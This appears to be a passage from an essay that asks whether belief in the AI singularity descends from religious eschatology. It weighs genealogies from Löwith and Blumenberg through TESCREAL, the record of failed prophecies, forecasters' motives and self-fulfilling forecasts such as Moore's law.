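Geraci's pattern also fits warnings less well than hopes, since no one receives a new body in Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. A distinction in Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* explains why: the moral order of the universe finally triumphs in a religious apocalypse, whereas extinction removes the only creatures known to care about morality, and the universe continues without them. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, thinks this second possibility is distinctly modern.

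### Löwith and Blumenberg

Arguments about descent go back to a dispute between two German philosophers after the Second World War. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian eschatology. In his account, the ancient Greeks saw history as a series of cycles, while Jews and Christians saw it as one story that leads to a fulfilment. Modern thinkers, he argued, kept the story but replaced the kingdom of God with a better society on earth. One of his examples was Condorcet, who despised the Church. Moynihan explains that Löwith's argument was a serious charge because modern thinkers claimed to have broken with dogma and to rely on their own reasoning.

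Hans Blumenberg answered Löwith most fully in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He said that anyone who accuses modern thinkers of taking over a Christian idea has to identify the idea, show that it was Christian first and show how they took it over. He thought Löwith had not done this for progress. In eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas a believer in progress extends into the future what people are already doing. Blumenberg also found other sources for the idea of progress, such as astronomy, in which each generation could build on centuries of earlier observations.

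Blumenberg accepted that Christianity had left behind the questions of what history as a whole is for and how it will end. People kept asking these questions after they stopped believing the Christian answers, and modern thinkers stretched the modest idea of accumulating knowledge until it seemed to answer them. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that the modern idea took over the role of the Christian answers but not their content.

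Kurzweil's argument divides along these lines. His claim that computing keeps getting cheaper has no Christian content, and he supports it with data on forty-nine machines. Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine is also about ordinary causes. But the price of computing does not imply Kurzweil's claim that filling the universe with intelligence is "the destiny of the universe". This claim answers a question about the purpose of everything, and Blumenberg's theory explains well why someone might want to draw that answer from a price curve.

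Both philosophers separated progress from religion more sharply than many people did at the time. Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and minister, believed that scientific progress was God's plan for humanity, and the historian David Spadafora has shown that such views were common in eighteenth-century Britain. Priestley didn't need to secularize eschatology, because he saw no conflict between progress and religion. Hopes for technology in Britain and America could therefore pass from one generation to the next with their religious content intact.

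### From monks to machines

David Noble, a historian of technology, tried to trace a line from medieval Christian thought to modern technology in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He began with John Scotus Erigena, a ninth-century Irish philosopher who thought the practical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble followed the idea through medieval monasteries and Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who expected a new age on earth, to Francis Bacon, who hoped science would restore Adam's mastery over nature. He argued that the same hope drives modern work on nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI.

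Noble's evidence is good for Bacon, who stated the hope openly, and for the American space programme, which employed many devout Christians. It is weaker for AI. He quoted Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on minds that leave their bodies behind, but this shows only that their ideas resemble religious ones, not that they had a religious motive. It seems unlikely that people would pass on such a motive for a thousand years without mentioning it.

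In Russia, Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox Christian and Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's "common task" was to resurrect every dead ancestor by scientific means and find room for them on other planets. He guided the reading of the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who became a pioneer of rocket theory.

In *Black Mass* (2007), the British philosopher John Gray argued that communism and other modern utopias continued Christian myths about the end of history. *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) discusses Leonid Krasin, a Bolshevik engineer who believed that science would one day resurrect the dead and who helped to organise the preservation of Lenin's body. Gray saw Kurzweil as another person trying to escape death through science.

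Gray connects Kurzweil with the Russians by their similar aims, not by a line of influence. Kurzweil hopes that AI will be able to recreate his late father, whose papers he has kept in boxes. Fedorov would have approved, but Kurzweil could have formed this hope simply because he missed his father, without having read Fedorov.

A more likely ancestor is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Moynihan recounts that he had a vision of the future of intelligence while serving as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. Teilhard taught that matter had given rise to life and life to mind, that communications were joining human minds into a kind of planetary brain, and that everything would converge on an "Omega Point", which he identified with God. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler took up the Omega Point by name, and Tipler later argued that computers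 near the end of the universe would resurrect everyone who had ever lived.

Kurzweil's six epochs follow much the same order as Teilhard's stages, but he did not say he got them from Teilhard. The similarity of the early epochs is weak evidence that he did, because any summary of the universe's history has to put atoms before cells and cells before brains. The last epoch, in which the universe wakes up, is more distinctive. Tipler's work was well known by 2005, so Kurzweil could easily have found the idea there, though that doesn't prove he did.

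Geraci also traces the salvation that technology promises to Christian theology, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book on AI in India and the United States. Comparing countries is a better test of this claim than listing another parallel. If the hope came from Christianity, it should have appeared earlier and more often among engineers who grew up in Christian cultures. The test gets harder to run every year, though, because an engineer in Bangalore can now learn about the singularity from the same American books and companies as an engineer in Boston.

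Some Christians welcome the idea that belief in the singularity descends from Christianity. First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened* relies on the French thinker René Girard, who argued that the crucifixion exposed the innocence of scapegoats, and that people then stopped blaming witches for their misfortunes and began to look for natural causes. According to the article, Christianity therefore made science possible. The article also describes fears about AI, calls to end economic growth and faith in cryptocurrency as secularised eschatologies, but an origin shared by so many different beliefs can't explain much about any one of them.

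### The TESCREAL genealogy

A much shorter genealogy has had more influence on the debate about AI. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. The first four are transhumanism and three variants of it: extropianism, the name of the organised transhumanist movement around 1990; singularitarianism; and cosmism, a vision of humans merging with technology and spreading through space. The others are rationalism, which grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong; effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good; and longtermism, which gives great weight to effects on the distant future.

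Torres wrote in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the movements had run together like suburbs without clear borders. The article describes transhumanism as "a new, secular religion", invented by atheists who missed the meaning and hope that traditional religion provides. This religion offers eternal life, a heaven that people build for themselves and a form of resurrection, in which a company freezes the dead until someone can revive them.

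Gebru and Torres also trace the movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, an institute Gebru founded, states that the eugenicists' racism and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

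Anyone who traces the idea of the singularity to both eugenics and Christian eschatology has to explain how the two fit together. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, suggests a connection in a 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to replace religion as the guide for both governments and marriages.

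Van Geuns nevertheless thinks the argument from ancestry fails, because too much of modern science is connected with eugenics for the connection to count against AI in particular. Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and statistics developed alongside it.

The genealogy is much stronger on recent events. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's early funders included people from effective altruism. According to Truthdig, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, was an early investor in DeepMind. A claim of descent needs evidence like this, which shows that people who expected superhuman AI helped create the companies now trying to build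 it. Their role is important whether or not they had a religion.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan, a writer who belongs to the rationalist community, agrees that the acronym can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan points out that Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, about elections and free speech, without having the same programme. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no wish to become posthuman. Brennan told Religion News Service that it was dishonest to put Andreessen in the same group. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal.

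In reply to the charge that belief in the singularity is religious, Brennan wrote that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. The example is slightly awkward because the manifesto describes its own position as religious humanism.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that some anger is justified when a movement is powerful and dangerous. The anger may be justified, but this reply doesn't address Lazar's point about history. Turing wrote about thinking machines decades before extropianism began, and many engineers work on AI because the problems are interesting and the jobs pay well.

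Hughes also rejects the acronym TESCREAL, although he had traced the millennial roots of transhumanism himself. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote that it turns a complicated set of beliefs into a single thing and attributes it to a small elite, as conspiracy theories do. They discussed their objections on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, argues that when people who use the acronym talk about millenarianism, they themselves echo Christian debates of the early and middle twentieth century about whether history has a fixed direction.

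### What believers say and do

In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, described a transhumanist conference in Britain where participants looked forward to a life in space without suffering or death. They spoke as if they belonged to an elect who could already see what was coming. She contrasted them with people online who despaired because they thought AI would end the world. Belief in the Last Judgement has likewise given some people hope and others dread.

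Singler has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future AI does so much good that it would be right to punish anyone who knew it was possible and didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the site banned discussion of it for several years. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward or punishment is reason enough to believe in God. A few readers were badly frightened, as some people are by sermons about hell. But most of the community rejected the argument, so it is poor evidence of what its members believed.

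Religious language is even weaker evidence. Singler collected posts by people who said that an algorithm had "blessed" them, for example with an empty row on a flight, but many were probably joking. National Catholic Reporter reports that people in Silicon Valley talk about AI in increasingly religious terms. But people also use religious language for things that aren't religious. Newspapers, for example, often call the Higgs boson the "God particle."

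Direct testimony is more useful. Torres grew up in an evangelical family, lost their faith and then took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". Kurzweil has written that a main role of religion was to reconcile people to death, but he would rather prevent death. When someone asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." For both of them, the singularity replaced religion in one of its roles, or at least competed with it. But Torres is now a fierce critic of the movement and Kurzweil is its most famous member, so neither is typical.

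Rationalists have also created a ritual, the Secular Solstice. Since 2011 some of them have met for it in December to put out the lights and sing about human progress and the danger of extinction. The similarity to a religious service is deliberate, because the organisers wanted to provide some of what people get from one. However, people can enjoy the event without expecting a singularity.

Brennan told Religion News Service about parties at which half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares such quarrels to fights between denominations and calls the whole movement more influential than most religions. But secular institutions such as central banks are also very influential, so influence is a poor test of whether something is a religion. The parties are also hard to interpret, because the guests keep attending,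 while members of a strict sect would probably refuse to drink with people they thought were destroying the world.

All this evidence comes from people committed enough to attend a conference, post on a forum or talk to a reporter. A stronger study would compare engineers who expect the singularity with similar engineers who don't. If the believers were less afraid of death, or were more likely to have left a religion shortly before adopting the idea, that would be good evidence that the idea serves a religious function. If they differed only in what they had read about AI, the simpler explanation would be that they hold a belief about technology.

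### Scholars who distrust the label

Moynihan thinks people mostly use "secular religion" as an insult. Opponents of climate policy use it against climate scientists, and conservatives use it against "woke" politics. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and police arrested a suspect who had written about his fear that AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, but Andreessen blamed the preachers of an "apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson.

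Moynihan doesn't deny religion's influence. He compares worries about superintelligence with those of medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who distinguished what God had chosen to do from everything an all-powerful being could do. AI researchers make a similar distinction between a machine that shares human aims and one that could do anything. But the parallel doesn't require the worries about superintelligence to have come from theology, because anyone who imagines an agent that nothing can restrain will soon ask what it might decide to do.

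Moynihan, following Blumenberg, argues that religion taught people to expect a final answer, and that they overstretch sensible ideas to supply one. His example is the hope that a superintelligence with the right values would settle every question and bring history to a happy close. He suspects he made the same mistake at the end of his own book on extinction.

Other scholars reject the choice between religious and secular. The historian Helge Jordheim argues that several kinds of historical time exist side by side, an idea known as multiple temporalities. An engineer, for example, might plan by the quarter, expect AGI in three years and go to church at Easter. Lorenz Trein has applied the idea to the history of secularisation. In the usual account, a religious age gave way to a secular one, and the singularity must belong either to the secular age or to what remains of the religious one.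 Trein treats that account as a story modern people tell about themselves.

This approach treats the argument over the label as a subject of study. The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" partly because of its millenarian overtones, while some theologians dismiss transhumanism as a fake religion. Both want a clear border between science and faith, though for opposite reasons. Neither position easily accommodates Tipler, or the Mormons, Christians and Buddhists who call themselves transhumanists. The idea of multiple temporalities describes this range of people well, but it is less help with historical questions, such as whether Kurzweil took his last epoch from Teilhard, which still depends on what he read.

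Van Geuns would keep the phrase "secular religion", but as a way to spot where someone is announcing a new age and examine how they do it, rather than as an accusation. Altman, for example, has announced an "intelligence age". He wrote that society is itself "a form of advanced intelligence" and that earlier generations built the scaffolding for further progress. Galton had similarly treated religion as preparation for science, and both writers present the past as an early version of what they are offering.

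Historians also describe the past this way when they write about the origins of the Industrial Revolution, so the pattern alone doesn't make Altman's announcement religious. Van Geuns's more original point is that this handover is partly a transfer of property. Companies train their models on what people have written and drawn over centuries, then sell the resulting intelligence by subscription.

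## Does a religious shape count against a forecast?

A forecast can come true even if it resembles a prophecy, descends from one and comforts its believers. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have a ring. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

Critics of the singularity can avoid the fallacy by explaining why a likeness to religion bears on the truth of the forecast. Some point out that end-times predictions have always failed. Others argue that people believe in the singularity for reasons unrelated to evidence, or that believers refuse to let any evidence count against it.

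### Two hundred failed prophecies

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 occasions on which someone predicted an apocalypse, and says that the AI version is no different. The warnings are therefore "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. The argument has three steps:

1. Every end-times prediction whose date has passed has failed.
2. The singularity is an end-times prediction.
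3. Therefore, it will probably fail.

The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so any list of such predictions will contain only failures, whether the danger was large or small. This argument doesn't help Kurzweil, because people would survive the singularity he predicts. Many of the failures also came from one bad method, in which Christians calculated date after date from the same few passages in Daniel and Revelation, so they are little evidence against a forecast made by a different method.

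The claim that the singularity belongs on the list matters more, because the choice of comparison class sets the starting probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, estimates a probability by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. After 200 failures and no successes, it gives 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. Comparing the singularity with predicted technologies would give a much higher starting probability. Armstrong's volunteers rated about a quarter of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 as true, so 25 per cent is a reasonable figure for technological forecasts made twenty years ahead.

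Bayes's theorem revises either figure by multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose the forecast is human-level AI by 2045, the evidence is AI's progress up to 2026, and that progress is ten times more likely if the forecast is true. The failed prophecies give starting odds of 1 to 201, which become 10 to 201, a probability of about 5 per cent. The predicted technologies give starting odds of 1 to 3, which become 10 to 3, or about 77 per cent.

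| Comparison class | Before the evidence | Evidence 10 times likelier if true | Evidence 100 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-times predictions | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% sure it is an end-times prediction, otherwise a technology | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| Predicted technologies | 25% | 77% | 97% |

The multipliers are invented, but they show that two people who agree about all the evidence can still differ by 72 percentage points because they put the singularity in different classes. The middle row weakens the case for relying on the list of prophecies. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the singularity belongs on that list should still end up with a probability of 23 per cent, because most of that figure comes from the small chance that it is an ordinary technological forecast.

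The best way to choose a reference class is to ask what would cause the event and how the forecaster could know about it. A forecaster who measures what machines can do is at least studying a possible cause of human-level AI, while a preacher who adds up the years in Daniel has no access to anything that would bring about the end of the world. By that test, forecasts of human-level AI belong with forecasts of other technologies.

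That class also contains plenty of failures, and the forecasts in it that extend a curve are risky. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker (2025), an American science writer, gives the example of human speed. For thousands of years nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Steam trains matched that by 1830, followed by cars, aeroplanes and rockets. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on their way back from the Moon. Top speed had doubled about every fifteen years since 1830. If that had continued, astronauts would have been travelling at about 330,000 miles an hour by 2024, but the Apollo 10 record still stood when Becker wrote.

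This is a better objection to Kurzweil than a list of failed messiahs, because it has the same structure as his own argument. One technology replaced another several times, the overall trend continued through each change, and then no replacement came. It shows that a century of successful replacements in computing doesn't guarantee another, though computing may not stop in the same way.

In the *Scientific American* interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg. Yudkowsky objected to the word "cyborg" because every detail added to a story makes it less probable, even though it may make the story more convincing. He cited an experiment at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group of experts gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a complete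 breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union than another group gave to the breakdown alone. These judgments were inconsistent, because two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

His point applies to Kurzweil's whole story. Suppose that human-level AI by 2045 has a probability of 77 per cent, that it has an even chance of leading to runaway improvement, and that the runaway has an even chance of ending well for people. The whole story then has a probability of only 19 per cent. The happy ending also belongs in a different class from the machine, which resembles other predicted machines, because it resembles predictions of utopia, and those have a terrible record.

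Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, questioned the timing instead. In the Scientific American article *In the Year 9595*, he wrote that he becomes suspicious when a prophet expects the biggest event in history to happen in the prophet's own lifetime. He wanted to hear a futurist predict, for once, that "it" would happen in 2525 or 7510. He based his objection on the Copernican principle, the idea that people should not assume they occupy a special place.

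The principle has some force, but less than the length of human history suggests. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and more than 8 billion of them are alive now. A person picked at random from everyone born so far would have about a 7 per cent chance of being alive today, even though a lifetime is a tiny fraction of the time humans have existed. Some generation also has to be alive when any large change happens, and the people who lived through the first nuclear explosion were right to think theirs was unusual.

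### What Kurzweil and others want to be true

A debunking argument says that a belief is unjustified because the reasons people hold it have no connection with whether it is true. Applied to the singularity, it runs:

1. People believe in the singularity because they fear death, want their lives to have meaning or expect to make money from it.
2. None of these motives makes a person more likely to be right.
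3. Therefore, their belief gives nobody else a reason to share it.

A forecast's religious shape doesn't show that it is probably false, although some critics say it does. Suppose an expert would say "yes" 80 per cent of the time if a forecast were true and 20 per cent if it were false. Hearing "yes" should move someone from even odds to 80 per cent. If the expert turns out to own shares in the project and would have said "yes" in either case, the probability goes back to 50 per cent. It doesn't fall below that, because an answer that doesn't depend on the facts is not evidence that the forecast is false.

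Kurzweil's fear of death is easy to document. His father, a conductor who had fled Austria in 1938, died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57, when Kurzweil was 22. Becker reports that Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to this loss. Kurzweil plans for small robots to collect DNA from around his father's grave and memories from the brains of people who knew him. An AI would combine this material with fifty boxes of letters, music and bills. Kurzweil says the result would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived.

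Kurzweil has already made a simple version, a chatbot that finds answers in his father's writings. When he asked it about the meaning of life, it replied, "Love." If he dies before 2029, which he says "would be a setback", he would leave instructions for later machines to scan his frozen body and rebuild him.

The wish for meaning is harder to measure, but some believers have described it. Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, said in 1994 that people have a deep need for transcendence and had until then lacked the technology to satisfy it. *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common*, a 2011 column in First Things, called the singularity a materialist version of the Rapture and suggested that "the same impetuses" were at work. The column came out the day before a widely publicised date for the Second Coming.

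Money is the simplest of the motives. *Scientific American*'s *Singularity Schtick* repeated a *New York Times* report that executives and investors were competing to pay up to $25,000 for courses at Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded. In March 2025, under the headline "New funding to build towards AGI", OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion. That October, Will Douglas Heaven argued in *MIT Technology Review* that AGI had become "the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time" and had taken over an entire industry.

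Becker suggests another benefit for the people who build the technology. If its course is inevitable, they are only discovering what was going to happen anyway, and nobody can blame them for the results.

The motives exist, but they don't fully explain the forecasts. Missing his father gives Kurzweil a reason to hope for machines that can bring back the dead, but no particular reason to choose 2029 over 2019. The price of computing would be the same if his father had lived. Many doctors study a disease because it killed someone they loved, and other doctors still judge their work by the results of their trials.

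Fear of death also fails to explain the pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including them, which seems to offer them little comfort. A critic could suggest instead that they enjoy feeling important, but a critic who switches motives whenever one doesn't fit can explain any belief. The data on forecasters' ages also gave little support to the idea that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them.

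People can have motives for disbelief too. In 1950 Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful and so people should hope they were impossible. He thought it might be especially common among intellectuals, who value the power of thought most highly and base their sense of superiority on it. Translators and programmers have an obvious reason to hope that machines will not improve much further. Sceptics also sell books, and a professor risks less embarrassment by predicting nothing unusual than by predicting the end of the human era.

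Since both sides have motives, pointing them out can't settle the question. Horgan had described the singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change. When he asked Yudkowsky in an interview why that was wrong, Yudkowsky replied, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." Some people will be escapists whether or not a machine can improve itself without limit. In Bayesian terms, their escapism is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the odds.

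Yudkowsky compared the critics to people who reject goblins in the closet because only foolish people believe in them. He thought they should open the closet and look. Nobody can observe a self-improving machine until someone builds one, but he suggested asking what else would be true if such a machine were bound to run out of improvements soon after reaching human level. In that case, he would expect chess programs to have become much harder to improve once they passed the best humans, and he said this had not happened. He also noted that signals travel along human nerves at about a millionth of the speed of light, which makes it unlikely that the brain is close to the best possible design.

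These are the right kind of arguments, but they support only a modest conclusion, that human-level intelligence is not a natural limit. They don't show that each improvement will lead to a larger one, as an intelligence explosion requires. Thorstad used chess ratings as evidence against such growth. Still, readers can check both men's claims about chess without knowing anything about their families.

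Yudkowsky's reply refutes the argument that the forecast is false because escapists believe it, but it doesn't support the popular argument that so many clever and successful people can't be wrong. Bill Gates and the founders of Google admired or supported Kurzweil, and the *Times* report implied that readers should therefore take the singularity seriously. *Singularity Schtick* answered that there are smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists too. This is a fair use of the comparison with religion, because it rebuts only a bad reason for believing the forecast and leaves the good ones open.

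Steven Kaas, a blogger who wrote about rationality, answered the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" in a post called "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". The simplest defence of that title is that belief in the Rapture and belief in the singularity promise similar things for different reasons. People in every age have wanted to escape death and see their parents again, so a preacher and an engineer could easily make the same promise independently. The important question is whether either can explain how it would happen. Kurzweil describes a mechanism with testable parts, some of which have failed.

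A forecaster's motives deserve more attention when the forecast lacks evidence. Moynihan argues that the return of theological themes in debates about AI should make people "thoughtfully vigilant" about how they frame the risks, without leading them to dismiss the risks. Kurzweil has a century of data on the price of computing, so his wishes hardly matter there. But he has no data to support his expectation that superhuman machines will have "great respect for their biological heritage", and his wishes as a devoted son probably played some part in it.

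### The flying saucers that did not come

The accusation that believers protect their forecast from refutation usually relies on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

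The three psychologists and paid observers joined the group under false pretences. According to their book, the believers had avoided publicity before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. The members then telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions, and try to reduce it. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy may find it easier to persuade others than to admit the mistake.

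If people generally react this way, a critic can argue that a singularity forecaster's continued confidence after a failed prediction is worthless as evidence. But the famous example of this reaction has turned out to be very weak. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and argues that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew this.

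The notes show that Martin's group was recruiting well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her main followers, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed his announcement, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Martin had clashed with the local police over her attempts to convert high-school students. In the spring, her extraterrestrials had told her to "spread the news".

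The observers also caused some of the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead gave him a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then returned, apparently overjoyed, and said that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

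The belief did not last long either. The group soon dissolved, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers published.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that Kelly's article should have paid more attention to how the members' wider belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He also doubted that flaws in one study did much damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance. Both points are reasonable. Martin's comment about the saucer sounds more like a reinterpretation than a confession of error, and psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in many other ways. But Kelly answers that the book was about the survival of a particular prophecy, and that belief in UFOs was common among people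 who had never heard of Martin.

Other studies suggest that a failed prediction usually hurts a movement. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group that did not start seeking converts after its prediction failed, and on a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after their dates passed. Scholars who concluded that movements usually survive may have overcounted survivors, because a movement that collapses leaves fewer people to interview. An influential 1985 review gave five examples of survival, including Martin's group. According to Kelly, two of the five fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

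The same prophet can defend a failed prediction and later give it up. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, predicted the Rapture for 21 May 2011, the date that prompted the *First Things* column. When it didn't happen, he said that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the physical end would follow on 21 October. When that date failed too, he gave up setting dates, and in March 2012 he called his prediction sinful.

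### What the forecasters did

Since failed prophets behave in different ways, critics can't assume how singularity forecasters react. They have to look at what each one did.

Kurzweil's record is the critics' best evidence. He grades his own predictions generously, and some have clearly failed. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty. It couldn't, but in 2024 he told an audience in Texas that people there would "absolutely" live for five hundred years. The detailed brain scans he expected in the 2020s have not arrived. Becker reports that scans of living human brains from outside the skull were hardly sharper in 2024 than in 2000. Kurzweil blamed safety concerns for slow progress in connecting brains to computers and suggested that engineers could test the devices on simulated brains, but he did not explain how they would build the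 simulations without the scans.

Kurzweil has been just as firm about nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting atoms in place. In 2003 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a published debate that this could not work, because making two molecules react takes more than pushing them together. Kurzweil decided that Drexler had won, and predicted that such machines would be making almost any product in the 2020s. No such machines exist, yet in 2024 he said that people had "actually shown" that nanotechnology could fit the computing power of all human brains into one litre, when there was only a theoretical sketch.

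This record is a good reason to discount Kurzweil's confidence about brains and nanotechnology. It is a weaker reason to discount his date for human-level AI, because other people have argued for similar dates by other methods, and because he has publicly bet Kapor money that a computer will pass his version of the Turing test by the end of 2029.

Other forecasters have been more willing to change their minds. In 1962 Good wrote that a computer able to design a better one would probably exist by 1978. Three years later he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. He made this change long before 1978, when his first forecast could have been proved wrong. Vinge listed the signs that would count against his forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier.

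Yudkowsky has dropped so many of Kurzweil's ideas that it is hard to call him a defender of the original prophecy. He told Horgan that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. He also doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from merging people with machines, and had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. But the forecast he still defends has no date, so it can't be refuted by a particular year passing without the predicted event. The same is true of a warning about nuclear war. Without a date, it is more important for the person giving the warning to say what they expect to see before the event.

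Heaven compared AGI with conspiracy theories partly because, he argued, the idea is flexible enough to survive when things don't go to plan. This is a fair criticism of a company that changes its definition whenever it misses a date, but not of the many forecasters who now write down a test and a deadline.

The same standard applies to sceptics. In 2012 Shermer wrote that AI was "centuries away" from matching human intelligence, because scientists couldn't explain how a roundworm thinks even with a complete diagram of its nervous system. They still can't, but machines now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, so failing to understand the worm was not the obstacle he thought. He ended the column by predicting that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be", which no event could confirm.

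In 2024 Rodney Brooks warned that another AI winter, a long period of stalled progress, might be just around the corner. It had not come by December 2026. Becker quoted the warning with approval, and added that no program could do everything researchers had listed for their 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which was to use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans, and improve itself. Machines now plainly use language and solve such problems, and they do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Sceptics who respond by adding to the list are also protecting a forecast from contrary evidence.

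### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a prediction about what people will do can lead them to do it. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Moore's law worked in a similar way. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The industry turned this trend into a target. Becker writes that it "isn't a law of nature; it was a decision", which executives could keep to only with careful planning and enormous amounts of money.

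A new generation of chips needs lenses, chemicals, machines and design software from many companies, all ready at about the same time. From the early 1990s American chip makers published a shared roadmap of what each new generation would require and when, and manufacturers in Europe and Asia joined it later in the decade. A lens maker could then invest in its next model knowing it would have customers. A chip maker that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too or lose business.

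Kurzweil treats the steady growth of computing as a sign that technology accelerates by its own nature. But if the growth was steady partly because thousands of engineers were working to a timetable, it is poor evidence about technologies without one, such as brain scanners.

Investors' belief in a forecast can also help make it come true. This weakens the debunking argument, which assumes that a wish for profit has nothing to do with the truth of a forecast. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of success with a billion dollars and a 50 per cent chance with a hundred billion, and investors will pay the larger sum only if they expect it to succeed. Their belief then makes success five times as likely. Something like this has happened in AI, where companies have used the promise of superhuman machines to raise money for chips and researchers. A critic can say that the promise was exaggerated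 when the companies made it, but not that it had no effect on the outcome.

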